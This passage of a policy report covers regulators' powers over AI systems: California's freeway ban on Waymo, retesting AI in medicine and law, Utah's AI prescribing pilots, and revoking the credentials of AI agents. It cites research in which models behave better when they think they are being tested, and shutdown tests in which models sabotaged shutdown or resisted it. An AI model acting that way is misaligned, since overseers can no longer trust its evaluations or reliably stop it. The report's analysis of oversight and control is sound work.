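Waymo was the first big test of the new powers. The company opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and its cars began having trouble with roadworks the following spring.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology of the incidents. On April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times. The company's Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding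 other hazards. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up with roadworks signs and police lights in view.

The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides. Waymo updated the software under a federal recall and began resuming freeway operations on June 25. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that freeway rides reopened to the public in Phoenix on July 29, with other cities to follow.

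The problem continued after the fix. Between October 1 and November 6, eight cars failed to recognise freeway lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or works vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of a later Waymo filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Two incidents drew the DMV's attention. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Video of the attempt circulated widely, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive on November 6, but three more cars drove into a coned-off work area on November 9.

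On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The same day, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, then Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The order became public on November 17.

Waymo had already pulled its cars off the freeways voluntarily once that year, and might well have done so again without an order. But under the order, Waymo can no longer decide for itself when they return in California and must first satisfy the DMV. Waymo had judged its own remedies good enough in April, in the summer and on November 6, and each time more cars drove into closed lanes afterwards.

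The DMV's actions before November are less clear. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" dating from May, but the spokesperson did not make clear who had imposed the restrictions. According to Waymo's federal filing, the company's own committee did. If the DMV left the matter to Waymo in May, it did so three weeks after gaining the power to order a restriction itself.

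The November order applies to Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company is therefore back at the first of California's three stages on freeways, though it remains at the third on city streets.

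To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The announced conditions include no mileage or error rate, and Waymo could not easily prove this through driving alone. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times from October 1 to November 9, or about eight times a month. At the same mileage, one month without an entry would be strong evidence that the rate had fallen. But to show with 95% confidence that it had fallen below one a year, Waymo would need about three years without an entry. The DMV will have to rely on simulations and staged closures as well, or accept a looser standard.

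If Waymo had received the order on the day it was made and used all five days to request a hearing, the DMV would have had until December 7 to hold one. The company has been conciliatory in public and says it is working with the DMV to resume. Its cars were still off the freeways at the start of December. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* calls the removal of freeway driving a stopgap while engineers work on a permanent fix for the problem with closed lanes.

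Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on city streets, so it can survive the order, whereas Cruise could not survive its suspension. The order does hurt Waymo's airport service, since its cars can still reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, but more slowly. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that airport trips represent "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock".

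### Safer on average, dangerous at roadworks

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company also claims 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Outside researchers have reached similar figures. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to 24sata's *Waymo robotaksi opet smije na autoceste nakon niza incidenata*. The researchers cautioned that differences in reporting rules and standards make it hard to compare people and machines, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways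 after software fix*.

If those figures are even roughly right, suspending Waymo's service can lead to more injuries. Waymo gives about a million rides a month in California. If the DMV had suspended the whole service there and every rider had switched to a car with a human driver, those riders would have been in about ten injury crashes a month, assuming five miles a trip and two injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. In Waymo's cars, they would have been in fewer than two. The suspension, meant to prevent errors that had not yet hurt anyone, would have caused roughly eight extra injury crashes a month.

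The case for the freeway ban is much stronger, partly because the safety record includes so little freeway driving. Waymo had driven just over a million fully autonomous freeway miles by February 2026. Even if that total had grown severalfold by June, nearly all of the 270 million miles would have been driven on other roads. A system that is excellent on city streets can therefore handle a particular freeway hazard poorly with little effect on its overall safety average.

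Another reason the roadworks errors barely show up in crash statistics is that none of the 11 incursions in October and November ended in a collision. Waymo regards this as reassuring, but it is weak evidence. The true chance of a collision could still be as high as 24% per incursion, at the 95% confidence level.

Whether keeping Waymo's cars off freeways reduces harm depends on how often an incursion would injure somebody. If the cars would drive a million freeway miles a month, human drivers would have one injury crash over that distance, and Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes holds on freeways too, then the ban causes about 0.8 extra injury crashes a month. At eight incursions a month, the ban prevents at least as many injury crashes as it causes if at least one incursion in ten would injure somebody. If a car hitting a road crew at freeway speed does as much harm as ten ordinary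 injury crashes, one incursion in a hundred is enough to justify the ban. Nobody knows the true figure, but a regulator would have been reckless to assume it was below one in a hundred.

People also drive into closed lanes, so it would help to compare how often they and Waymo's cars do so per freeway mile. Crash rates do not measure this. Waymo has said that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, 11 errors in 40 days would be about one in 36,000 passes. But those passes include construction zones on ordinary streets, and the cars' error rate is probably much higher at freeway closures.

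Driverless cars also put road workers at risk. A passenger can choose between Waymo and a more dangerous ride with a human driver, but a worker behind a line of cones has no such choice and gains nothing from the safer ride. Three cars made the same mistake at one closure in November and seven did so on one day in May, as one would expect of cars that share software. A crew that sees one robotaxi drive through the cones therefore has good reason to fear that another will follow.

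The DMV chose well because it removed the hazard and kept the service on city streets, where the evidence for Waymo's safety is strongest. Under the rules that applied to Cruise, the DMV would have had to suspend the whole permit or ask Waymo to cooperate. But Waymo's average crash rate should count for more as the ban goes on. If Waymo produces good evidence that its cars now stay out of closed lanes, each further month of the ban puts more people in cars that crash more often than Waymo's.

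### Texas and the United Kingdom

Texas began requiring permits later than California and requires less to obtain one. Since May 28, 2026, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially. It obtains this largely by certifying that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and it does not have to complete the staged mileage that California requires. Section 545.459 of the Texas Transportation Code allows the department to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation when a company's vehicles endanger the public. Texas therefore has the legal power to impose the same kind of freeway ban as California, but Waymo took its cars off Austin's freeways voluntarily in November 2026.

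The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates permission for the vehicle from permission for its operator. The government authorises a type of vehicle and holds a named company, usually its developer, responsible for how it drives. A separate operator needs a licence to run journeys with nobody in charge on board. If the software is faulty, ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation without revoking a well-run operator's licence. A careless operator could lose its licence while the same vehicles keep running elsewhere. This separation would address the problem in Nevada, where one developer's cars may run under another company's permit.

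The government has scheduled this main system for the second half of 2027. It planned to begin passenger pilots earlier under a separate permit scheme, which requires a taxi-like service to have the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Transport for London, the authority in London, can therefore veto the original permit, a power no Californian city has.

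## Re-examination: making an AI system prove its competence again

A regulator that doubts whether a permit holder is still competent can order a new test before deciding whether to withdraw the permit. Regulators have long done this with pilots and drivers. Retesting an AI system is harder, because software can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and the company may have changed the software since the last test.

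### Pilots, drivers and doctors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may re-examine a US pilot at any time under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates*. The section requires the FAA to give the pilot a reasonable basis for the request, described in detail. A typical reason is an accident that suggests poor skill. If the result shows that safety and the public interest require it, the FAA may amend, suspend or revoke any part of the certificate, so a pilot who flies badly on instruments might lose only the privilege of flying on instruments. A pilot who refuses the test can expect a suspension until they take it.

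The same section lets the FAA reinspect aircraft, engines and certified organisations at any time, but the agency has to explain why only when it re-examines a person. An AI system that flew an aircraft would presumably count as equipment, so the FAA could test it without giving its operator a reason.

In California, a police officer who sees signs that a driver is no longer fit to drive can request a priority re-examination, and the driver must contact the DMV within five working days or face suspension. Reports from doctors and relatives can also lead to re-examination. After the re-examination, the DMV may leave the licence unchanged, restrict it (to daylight driving, for example), suspend it or revoke it.

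Doctors are usually re-examined on a fixed schedule. A specialist certified by the American Board of Internal Medicine must keep passing assessments, either one long exam every ten years or batches of questions spread over five years. A doctor who fails loses the board's certification but keeps the state licence, although a hospital may require both.

If a new version of an AI system fails its retest, the company can often go back to the version that passed, a remedy that doesn't exist for pilots or doctors.

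### What a passed exam shows about software

Examiners infer more from a person's exam result than the exam tests. Someone who can answer 200 questions about medicines has usually spent years around patients and will probably notice when one looks ill. A language model can give the same answers without that experience.

The system may also have been trained on the exam questions, since they circulate online and developers train models on text from the internet. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 68 medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". This removed the familiar answer but left the required reasoning the same. All six models scored lower, by roughly 9 to 38 percentage points. Some of the drop may be due to the awkward format, which would trouble people too. A regulator can reduce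 the problem by writing new questions for every exam and keeping them secret.

Fresh exam questions would not show whether good answers carry over to practice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing information out of a patient, but a multiple-choice exam would not measure that. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar said in 2025 that models could excel at medical board exams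 and still struggle with the back-and-forth of a visit.

Law has the same gap. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the US bar exam in 2023, but Magesh, Surani and colleagues found in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. Bar exam candidates do not have to find and cite real cases, which is where these tools went wrong.

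The hardest problem for an examiner is that a model may recognise the exam. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that this recognition changes behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were in a test. A clean result may therefore overstate how well the model will behave in real use, as emissions tests did for Volkswagen's diesel cars.

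Reviewing live work avoids much of this. If doctors check a system's decisions on real requests, and nothing in a request shows whether anyone will check it, the system cannot limit its good behaviour to the cases that will be checked. But patients bear the risk of any error the reviewers miss.

### How much a clean record proves

An examiner can test software on 10,000 cases overnight, which no human pilot could do. The number of cases matters because a clean record is weak evidence about rare failures.

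If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. If a system completes 300 trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. It would need 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

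Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this method to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

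By comparison, the 50,000 test miles that California requires before deployment are few. If the cars completed them without a failure, that would show only that their failure rate is below about one in 17,000 miles. Human drivers average many more miles than that between injury crashes. The required miles can therefore expose a common fault, but they are too few to show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

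The trials also have to be independent and typical of the work. A thousand trips down one quiet street are much weaker evidence of competence than a thousand varied trips. Asking a language model the same question a hundred times mostly measures its consistency on that question.

### What survives a software update

Strictly speaking, each new version of the software starts with no record. A company that updated its cars every month would have to drive 275 million miles each month to prove the same thing about each version. Waymo's cars had driven 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they used more than one version of the software.

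An updated system should not have to rebuild its whole record when most of its behaviour has stayed the same. Suppose a system has handled 10,000 prescription renewals without a serious error, so its rate of serious errors is below 0.03%. The company replays those requests through a new version, which decides 300 of them differently. If doctors review those 300 and find no serious error, the new version has a clean record on all 10,000, and the same bound applies. This works only if the developers did not use those requests to build or tune the update, because the results could then overstate how well it handles new requests.

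Replay is less reliable when the system's actions affect what happens next. A chatbot that asked a different question would have received a different answer from the patient, and a car that braked earlier would have changed what the driver behind it did. In such cases engineers need a simulator, which can run millions of variations but contains only the hazards and human reactions that its builders put into it.

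Staged tests are the fastest way to produce evidence about a known weakness. If a self-driving car has trouble with closed lanes, 300 varied closures on a test track without an error would put its failure rate below 1% per closure. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 closures a month could still make up to ten errors a month, so staged tests are most useful for showing that a frequent error has become uncommon. They will not uncover faults that nobody thought to test for.

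### Which changes should trigger a retest

California requires the DMV's approval before a manufacturer deploys any of seven changes to a driverless service: new areas, new road types, new vehicle models, a much higher top speed, a different level of automation, different days or hours of operation, or operation in a condition, such as fog, that the permit had ruled out. The manufacturer must submit an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, drive another 25,000 autonomous test miles.

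Software updates are not on the list. On a literal reading of section 228.12, a company must complete another 25,000 test miles to start operating an hour earlier, but it can replace the neural network that steers its cars without applying. Manufacturers must even certify that they will issue updates as necessary to improve safety.

If every update had to wait for approval, a month of paperwork would keep a faulty version on the road for a month after engineers had fixed a dangerous fault. US medical-device law offers a compromise. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the company can release an update without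 a new application if the update fits the plan and passes its tests. A significant change outside the plan needs fresh authorisation.

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours on scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner, provided that the new version misses no more tumours than the old one on a set of scans reserved for testing. Using the software to recommend treatment would make it a different product. The scheme's weakness is that the company grades its own retest, although the FDA has approved the test and the passing standard and can inspect the records.

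California could adopt the same approach for driverless cars. A corrected map would need no new test. A change to how the car recognises roadworks would need tests with staged road closures and a replay of ordinary driving. A new driving model would need a much larger replay and some miles with a person on board. In an emergency, the company could release a fix first and finish the tests within days, keeping the previous version ready. Incidents should also trigger a retest, as they do for pilots, because a version that has passed every planned test can still fail on the road.

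A permit should also name the version that the regulator reviewed. Many operators rent their models from another company, which can change a model without any action by the operator.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah allows several companies to use AI for work that normally requires a professional licence. The best known is Doctronic, whose system has handled prescription renewals since January 2026. The patient proves their identity, photographs a pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system checks pharmacy records, then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

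The permission belongs to the company, Doctronic, and is a promise not to enforce certain rules rather than a licence. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12. Doctronic cannot transfer it without the Office's written consent. The Office can end it at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic loses its protection when it receives notice. A pilot can demand a reason before being retested, but Doctronic has no contractual right to one when the Office ends the agreement.

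The state also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI system authorised. Once doctors stop reading most renewals, a bad one may put nobody's professional licence at risk, though injured patients can still sue.

The agreement sets a period of supervised practice instead of an exam. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check 5–10% of renewals each month. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%, falling to 0.24% if none of the full 1,250 did. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no serious harm among the 1,250 patients.

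The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the system but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with Legion, whose AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second.

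Doctronic's early results fall well short of them. In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred 28% of all cases to a doctor, and doctors thought it was overcautious in 31% of those. Overall, doctors agreed with about 85% of its decisions. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care is a different task, so the two figures do not measure a decline, but they show that a regulator can learn little about one job from a high score in another.

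A disagreement is not necessarily dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). But Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the five-month results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A company should not be the only judge of whether its own system passes. In October 2026 the state announced outside evaluators for its health care pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

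### The medical board's attempt to stop the pilot

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking for an immediate halt to the state's AI prescription pilot. Members had complained in March that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients, and several called this practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

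The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that the board only advises and that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The doctor's review is a good answer for the first phase, when the system can only recommend, but it does not address the later phases, which most needed the board's advice.

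In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed narrowing the permission instead. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and similar medicines from the drug list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer screening questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor at about 90 days. The Office also wanted Doctronic to delete a term of service saying it could not be liable for medical malpractice. The Office decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record, partly because about a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Utah later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

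In October 2026, nine months in, a doctor still had to approve every Doctronic renewal before the system could act, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The state has therefore been more cautious in practice than the 250-patient figure suggests.

The agreement does not require a new test when the software changes, although both sides expect it to change, since Doctronic's proposal says that clinical outcomes will feed back into the system's training. The agreement sets the level of review by the number of patients, so a version installed after the 1,250th patient would go straight to monthly sampling. If that version made a serious error in one renewal in 200 and handled 2,000 renewals a month, it would make about ten such errors a month, and a 5% sample would have only a 39% chance of including any of them. According to TechTarget,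 Michelle Mello of Stanford University has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without facing the original scrutiny. The Office can already require extra safeguards, and could restart the 250-patient review whenever Doctronic replaces its model.

Utah has gone further by allowing prescriptions for drugs that no doctor had previously prescribed to the patient. Nolla Health began offering them on October 5, 2026, for eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month, HealthDay reports. Nolla met the licensing board before it won approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. A shorter trial is reasonable here because the likely side effects are redness and peeling. Utah approved two other pilots at the same time,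 in which August AI will refill existing prescriptions and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Both companies need the regulators' written approval, which is in effect a test, before they reduce human oversight.

### Who would hold an AI prescriber's or lawyer's licence

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The company therefore depends on Utah continuing to waive its rules and the FDA continuing not to intervene, and either could change its position.

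The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would give AI prescribing a firmer legal basis. An AI system could count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if state law authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill is unusual because it would recognise the system itself, and not only its operator, as the prescriber. Either the state or the FDA could end the arrangement by withdrawing its authorisation. The bill doesn't require an exam, but FDA authorisation would subject the system to the medical-device rules on software changes, which Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not do.

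In England, the firm still holds the permission, rather than the AI system. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The SRA examined how the firm would check the system's work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, where invented citations are a particular risk, and it needs the client's approval before taking any step. Named solicitors remain accountable for its output. If the system began to harm clients, the SRA could restrict or revoke the firm's authorisation and discipline the solicitors, so they have a professional reason to monitor the system.

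Neither Utah nor the SRA requires an AI system to take a professional exam, let alone retake one. Garfield's software, for example, did not have to sit the exams that its solicitors needed to qualify.

| Permission | Who holds it | Who can withdraw it | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot's certificate | The pilot | FAA | A reasonable basis for doubting competence |
| California driverless deployment permit | The manufacturer | California DMV | Any of seven listed changes |
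| US authorisation of an AI medical device | The manufacturer | FDA | A planned update, which the company tests itself, or a significant change outside the plan |
| Doctronic's agreement | The company | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Nothing automatic, though the Office can add safeguards |
| Garfield AI's authorisation | The law firm | SRA | No fixed trigger for the software |

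## Cutting credentials: tokens, keys and expiring permissions

Cancelling the credentials that let an AI agent reach other systems is often the quickest way to carry out an order to stop the agent. But a cancelled credential may keep working for minutes or hours, and jobs the agent has already started may finish without the credential.

### How an AI agent gets access

Suppose a traveller lets a travel company's AI agent read her online calendar. She signs in to the calendar company and approves the access. The calendar company's authorisation server then gives the travel company an access token, a string of characters that represents her permission. The program that runs the AI agent sends the token with every request, and the calendar service accepts it in place of her password. The server often issues a refresh token as well, which the program exchanges for a new access token when the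 old one expires. This arrangement is typical of OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another.

The language model does not need to handle the token. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the account's credentials sends the email. Cancelling those credentials therefore stops the email whatever the model produces.

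Telling the model to stop is much less reliable. Perez cites tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those tests used contrived situations. In a benchmark of more realistic ones, models resisted shutdown roughly 16% of the time, which is still far too high for an emergency control.

### Cancelling a token and checking one

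*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a program gives up a token. The program sends the token and its own credentials to the authorisation server, which checks the credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that program, and invalidates the token. If the token is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens issued under the same approval, if it can. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the program must assume that the token still works.

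This procedure suits a well-behaved program cleaning up after a user logs out or uninstalls an app. It is a poor defence against a program that misbehaves, because the program itself has to make the request. The traveller would do better to withdraw her approval through her calendar account. The calendar company can also cancel the tokens itself if it sees a threat.

How soon the cancellation takes effect depends on how the calendar service checks tokens. Some tokens are only reference numbers, so the service has to look up what each one permits on the authorisation server. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defined a standard query for this, in which the service sends the token and the server responds that it is active or inactive. The server has to check for revocation before responding, so a service that queries it every time will reject a cancelled token at the next request.

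Other tokens are self-contained. The server signs them, and they carry their own expiry time and list of permissions, so the service can verify them without contacting the server. But the signature stays valid after the server cancels the token, so a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a cancelled token until it expires. The revocation standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so in some systems revocation only stops the program from getting a new access token.

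Certificates involve the same choice. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a cryptographic key to the identity of a server, company or AI agent. Its issuer can publish a list of cancelled certificates for services to download, or answer a live query about a single certificate. A service that relies on yesterday's list will accept a certificate that the issuer cancelled this morning.

### How many calls still get through

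Suppose the AI agent makes two calls a second with a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes, and the traveller withdraws her permission halfway through. The agent can still make 3,600 calls in the remaining 30 minutes (2 × 1,800 seconds). If the token lasted five minutes and she withdrew her permission halfway through, the agent could still make 300 calls (2 × 150 seconds).

If she withdraws permission just after the server has issued a token, the figures double to 7,200 and 600. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a paper on revoking delegations between AI agents, suggests planning for v(TTL + δ) operations after a revocation, where v is the number of calls per second, TTL is the permission's lifetime, and δ is the time that news of the revocation takes to spread. With a five-minute lifetime and a ten-second delay, the formula gives 620 calls.

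Shorter token lifetimes mean more work for the issuing server. If 100,000 AI agents each hold one token, hourly renewal produces about 28 requests a second and five-minute renewal about 333. If each agent makes two calls a second, checking every call with the server would produce 200,000 requests a second. A service can reduce that load by caching, or reusing, each reply for 30 seconds. The server then handles about 3,300 checks a second, and a revoked agent can make at most about 60 more calls.

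Frequent renewal also makes an outage worse. Suppose the issuing server fails for ten minutes, and AI agents renew their tokens only at expiry. If the expiry times are evenly spread, about a sixth of the agents with hourly tokens lose access before the server recovers. All of those with five-minute tokens lose access within five minutes. If services check the token on every call, all access stops immediately unless they accept unchecked tokens during the outage, in which case they will accept revoked tokens too.

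Services can apply different checks to different actions. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn caching off. A bank could accept a short-lived token for reading a balance but require a live check before a payment. If one call in a hundred is a payment, live checks add 2,000 requests a second instead of 200,000, and revocation stops new payments almost immediately. For most AI agents that handle money, this is a better compromise than using one token lifetime for every action.

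### Shared accounts and chains of AI agents

If ten AI agents share one account and one key, a company cannot cancel the key for one agent without cancelling it for all ten. Its logs may also not show which agent made a particular call. Giving each agent its own credentials solves both problems, but the company then has more keys to manage.

Several AI agents can also delegate work to the same agent. Suppose a company's scheduling and billing agents both delegate to a document agent, which in turn uses a translation agent run by another firm. The company then withdraws the scheduling agent's delegation to the document agent. If it also cancels everything further down the chain, it cuts off the document and translation agents, even though the billing agent is still permitted to use them. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation.

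The opposite error can happen when billing has never delegated anything. The document and translation AI agents should then both lose their authority. But a company that can cancel credentials only in its own systems stops the document agent but not the translation agent at the other firm.

VERA gives an exact rule for who should lose authority. Draw the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow from each AI agent to any it has authorised. Let reach(G) be all the AI agents that some unbroken path connects to a trusted starting point, such as the company itself. Withdrawing one delegation, e, should then cancel

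reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

the AI agents that had a valid path before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example with billing, the rule cancels nobody, because the document AI agent still has a path through billing.

The rule can fail when a system applies it separately to several withdrawals made at once. Suppose the company withdraws both the scheduling and the billing delegations. Either withdrawal alone leaves the other path open, so a system that checks each one separately and combines the results will cancel no agents, even though the document AI agent has lost all its authority. Liu and colleagues found that, in random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one AI agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals. A system can avoid the mistake by removing all the delegations before it calculates, or by updating the graph after each one. This matters most in an emergency,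 when a company is likely to withdraw many delegations together.

VERA guarantees that a service can check the result itself, using signed records of delegations and withdrawals, without asking a central server. The guarantee assumes that any one valid path of delegation is enough. VERA would therefore give the wrong answer for a payment that needs two approvals, since losing either should stop the payment. The guarantee also assumes that companies do not sign contradictory records and that the service has received the withdrawal. VERA does not handle delivery, so the delays above still apply.

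The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They tested 320 withdrawals that left a shared agent with another valid path to authority. VERA preserved the agent's authority every time, while cancelling everything down the chain never did. Cancelling only within one organisation missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a company boundary.

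These perfect scores follow largely from the definitions, so they are stronger evidence that the code works than that the problem is common. Public software provides better evidence that it is common, since 31 of 47 workflows that the researchers extracted from 28 LangGraph applications contained a step with more than one parent. The verification time also looks manageable. For a graph of 2,000 AI agents, a service needed just under half a second to verify the proof, and it would do so once for each batch of revocations, not for every call.

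### Jobs already in the queue

Suppose the travel AI agent has reserved a hotel room and left an instruction in the hotel's queue to confirm the booking that night. The traveller cancels the task, withdraws the token and sees the program close. That night the hotel's system carries out the instruction and charges her card, because it checked the token when it accepted the instruction and does not check again.

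*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar case to show that work can continue even after a cancellation succeeds, a token is revoked and a program closes. Timers, automatic retries and credentials issued to other AI agents can outlast the program that created them. In the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other, cancellation is a request to stop, so a reply accepting it does not prove that the work has ended.

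Zhu and Wang propose first marking the user's authorisation as retired in a central ledger, which prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under it. Every service that can carry out an action then installs a "fence", a rule that refuses any later action depending on the retired authorisation. The services must also account for actions they accepted before the fence and for messages still in transit. Shared work can continue if someone else's current authorisation fully covers it, but the system must record the change explicitly.

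The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the retired authorisation can no longer cause a new action at any of the listed services. "Not quiescent" means that something is known to be still live. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, and a missing answer never counts as success, however long the wait. This is a good rule for emergencies, when people are tempted to take a lack of response as proof that everything has stopped.

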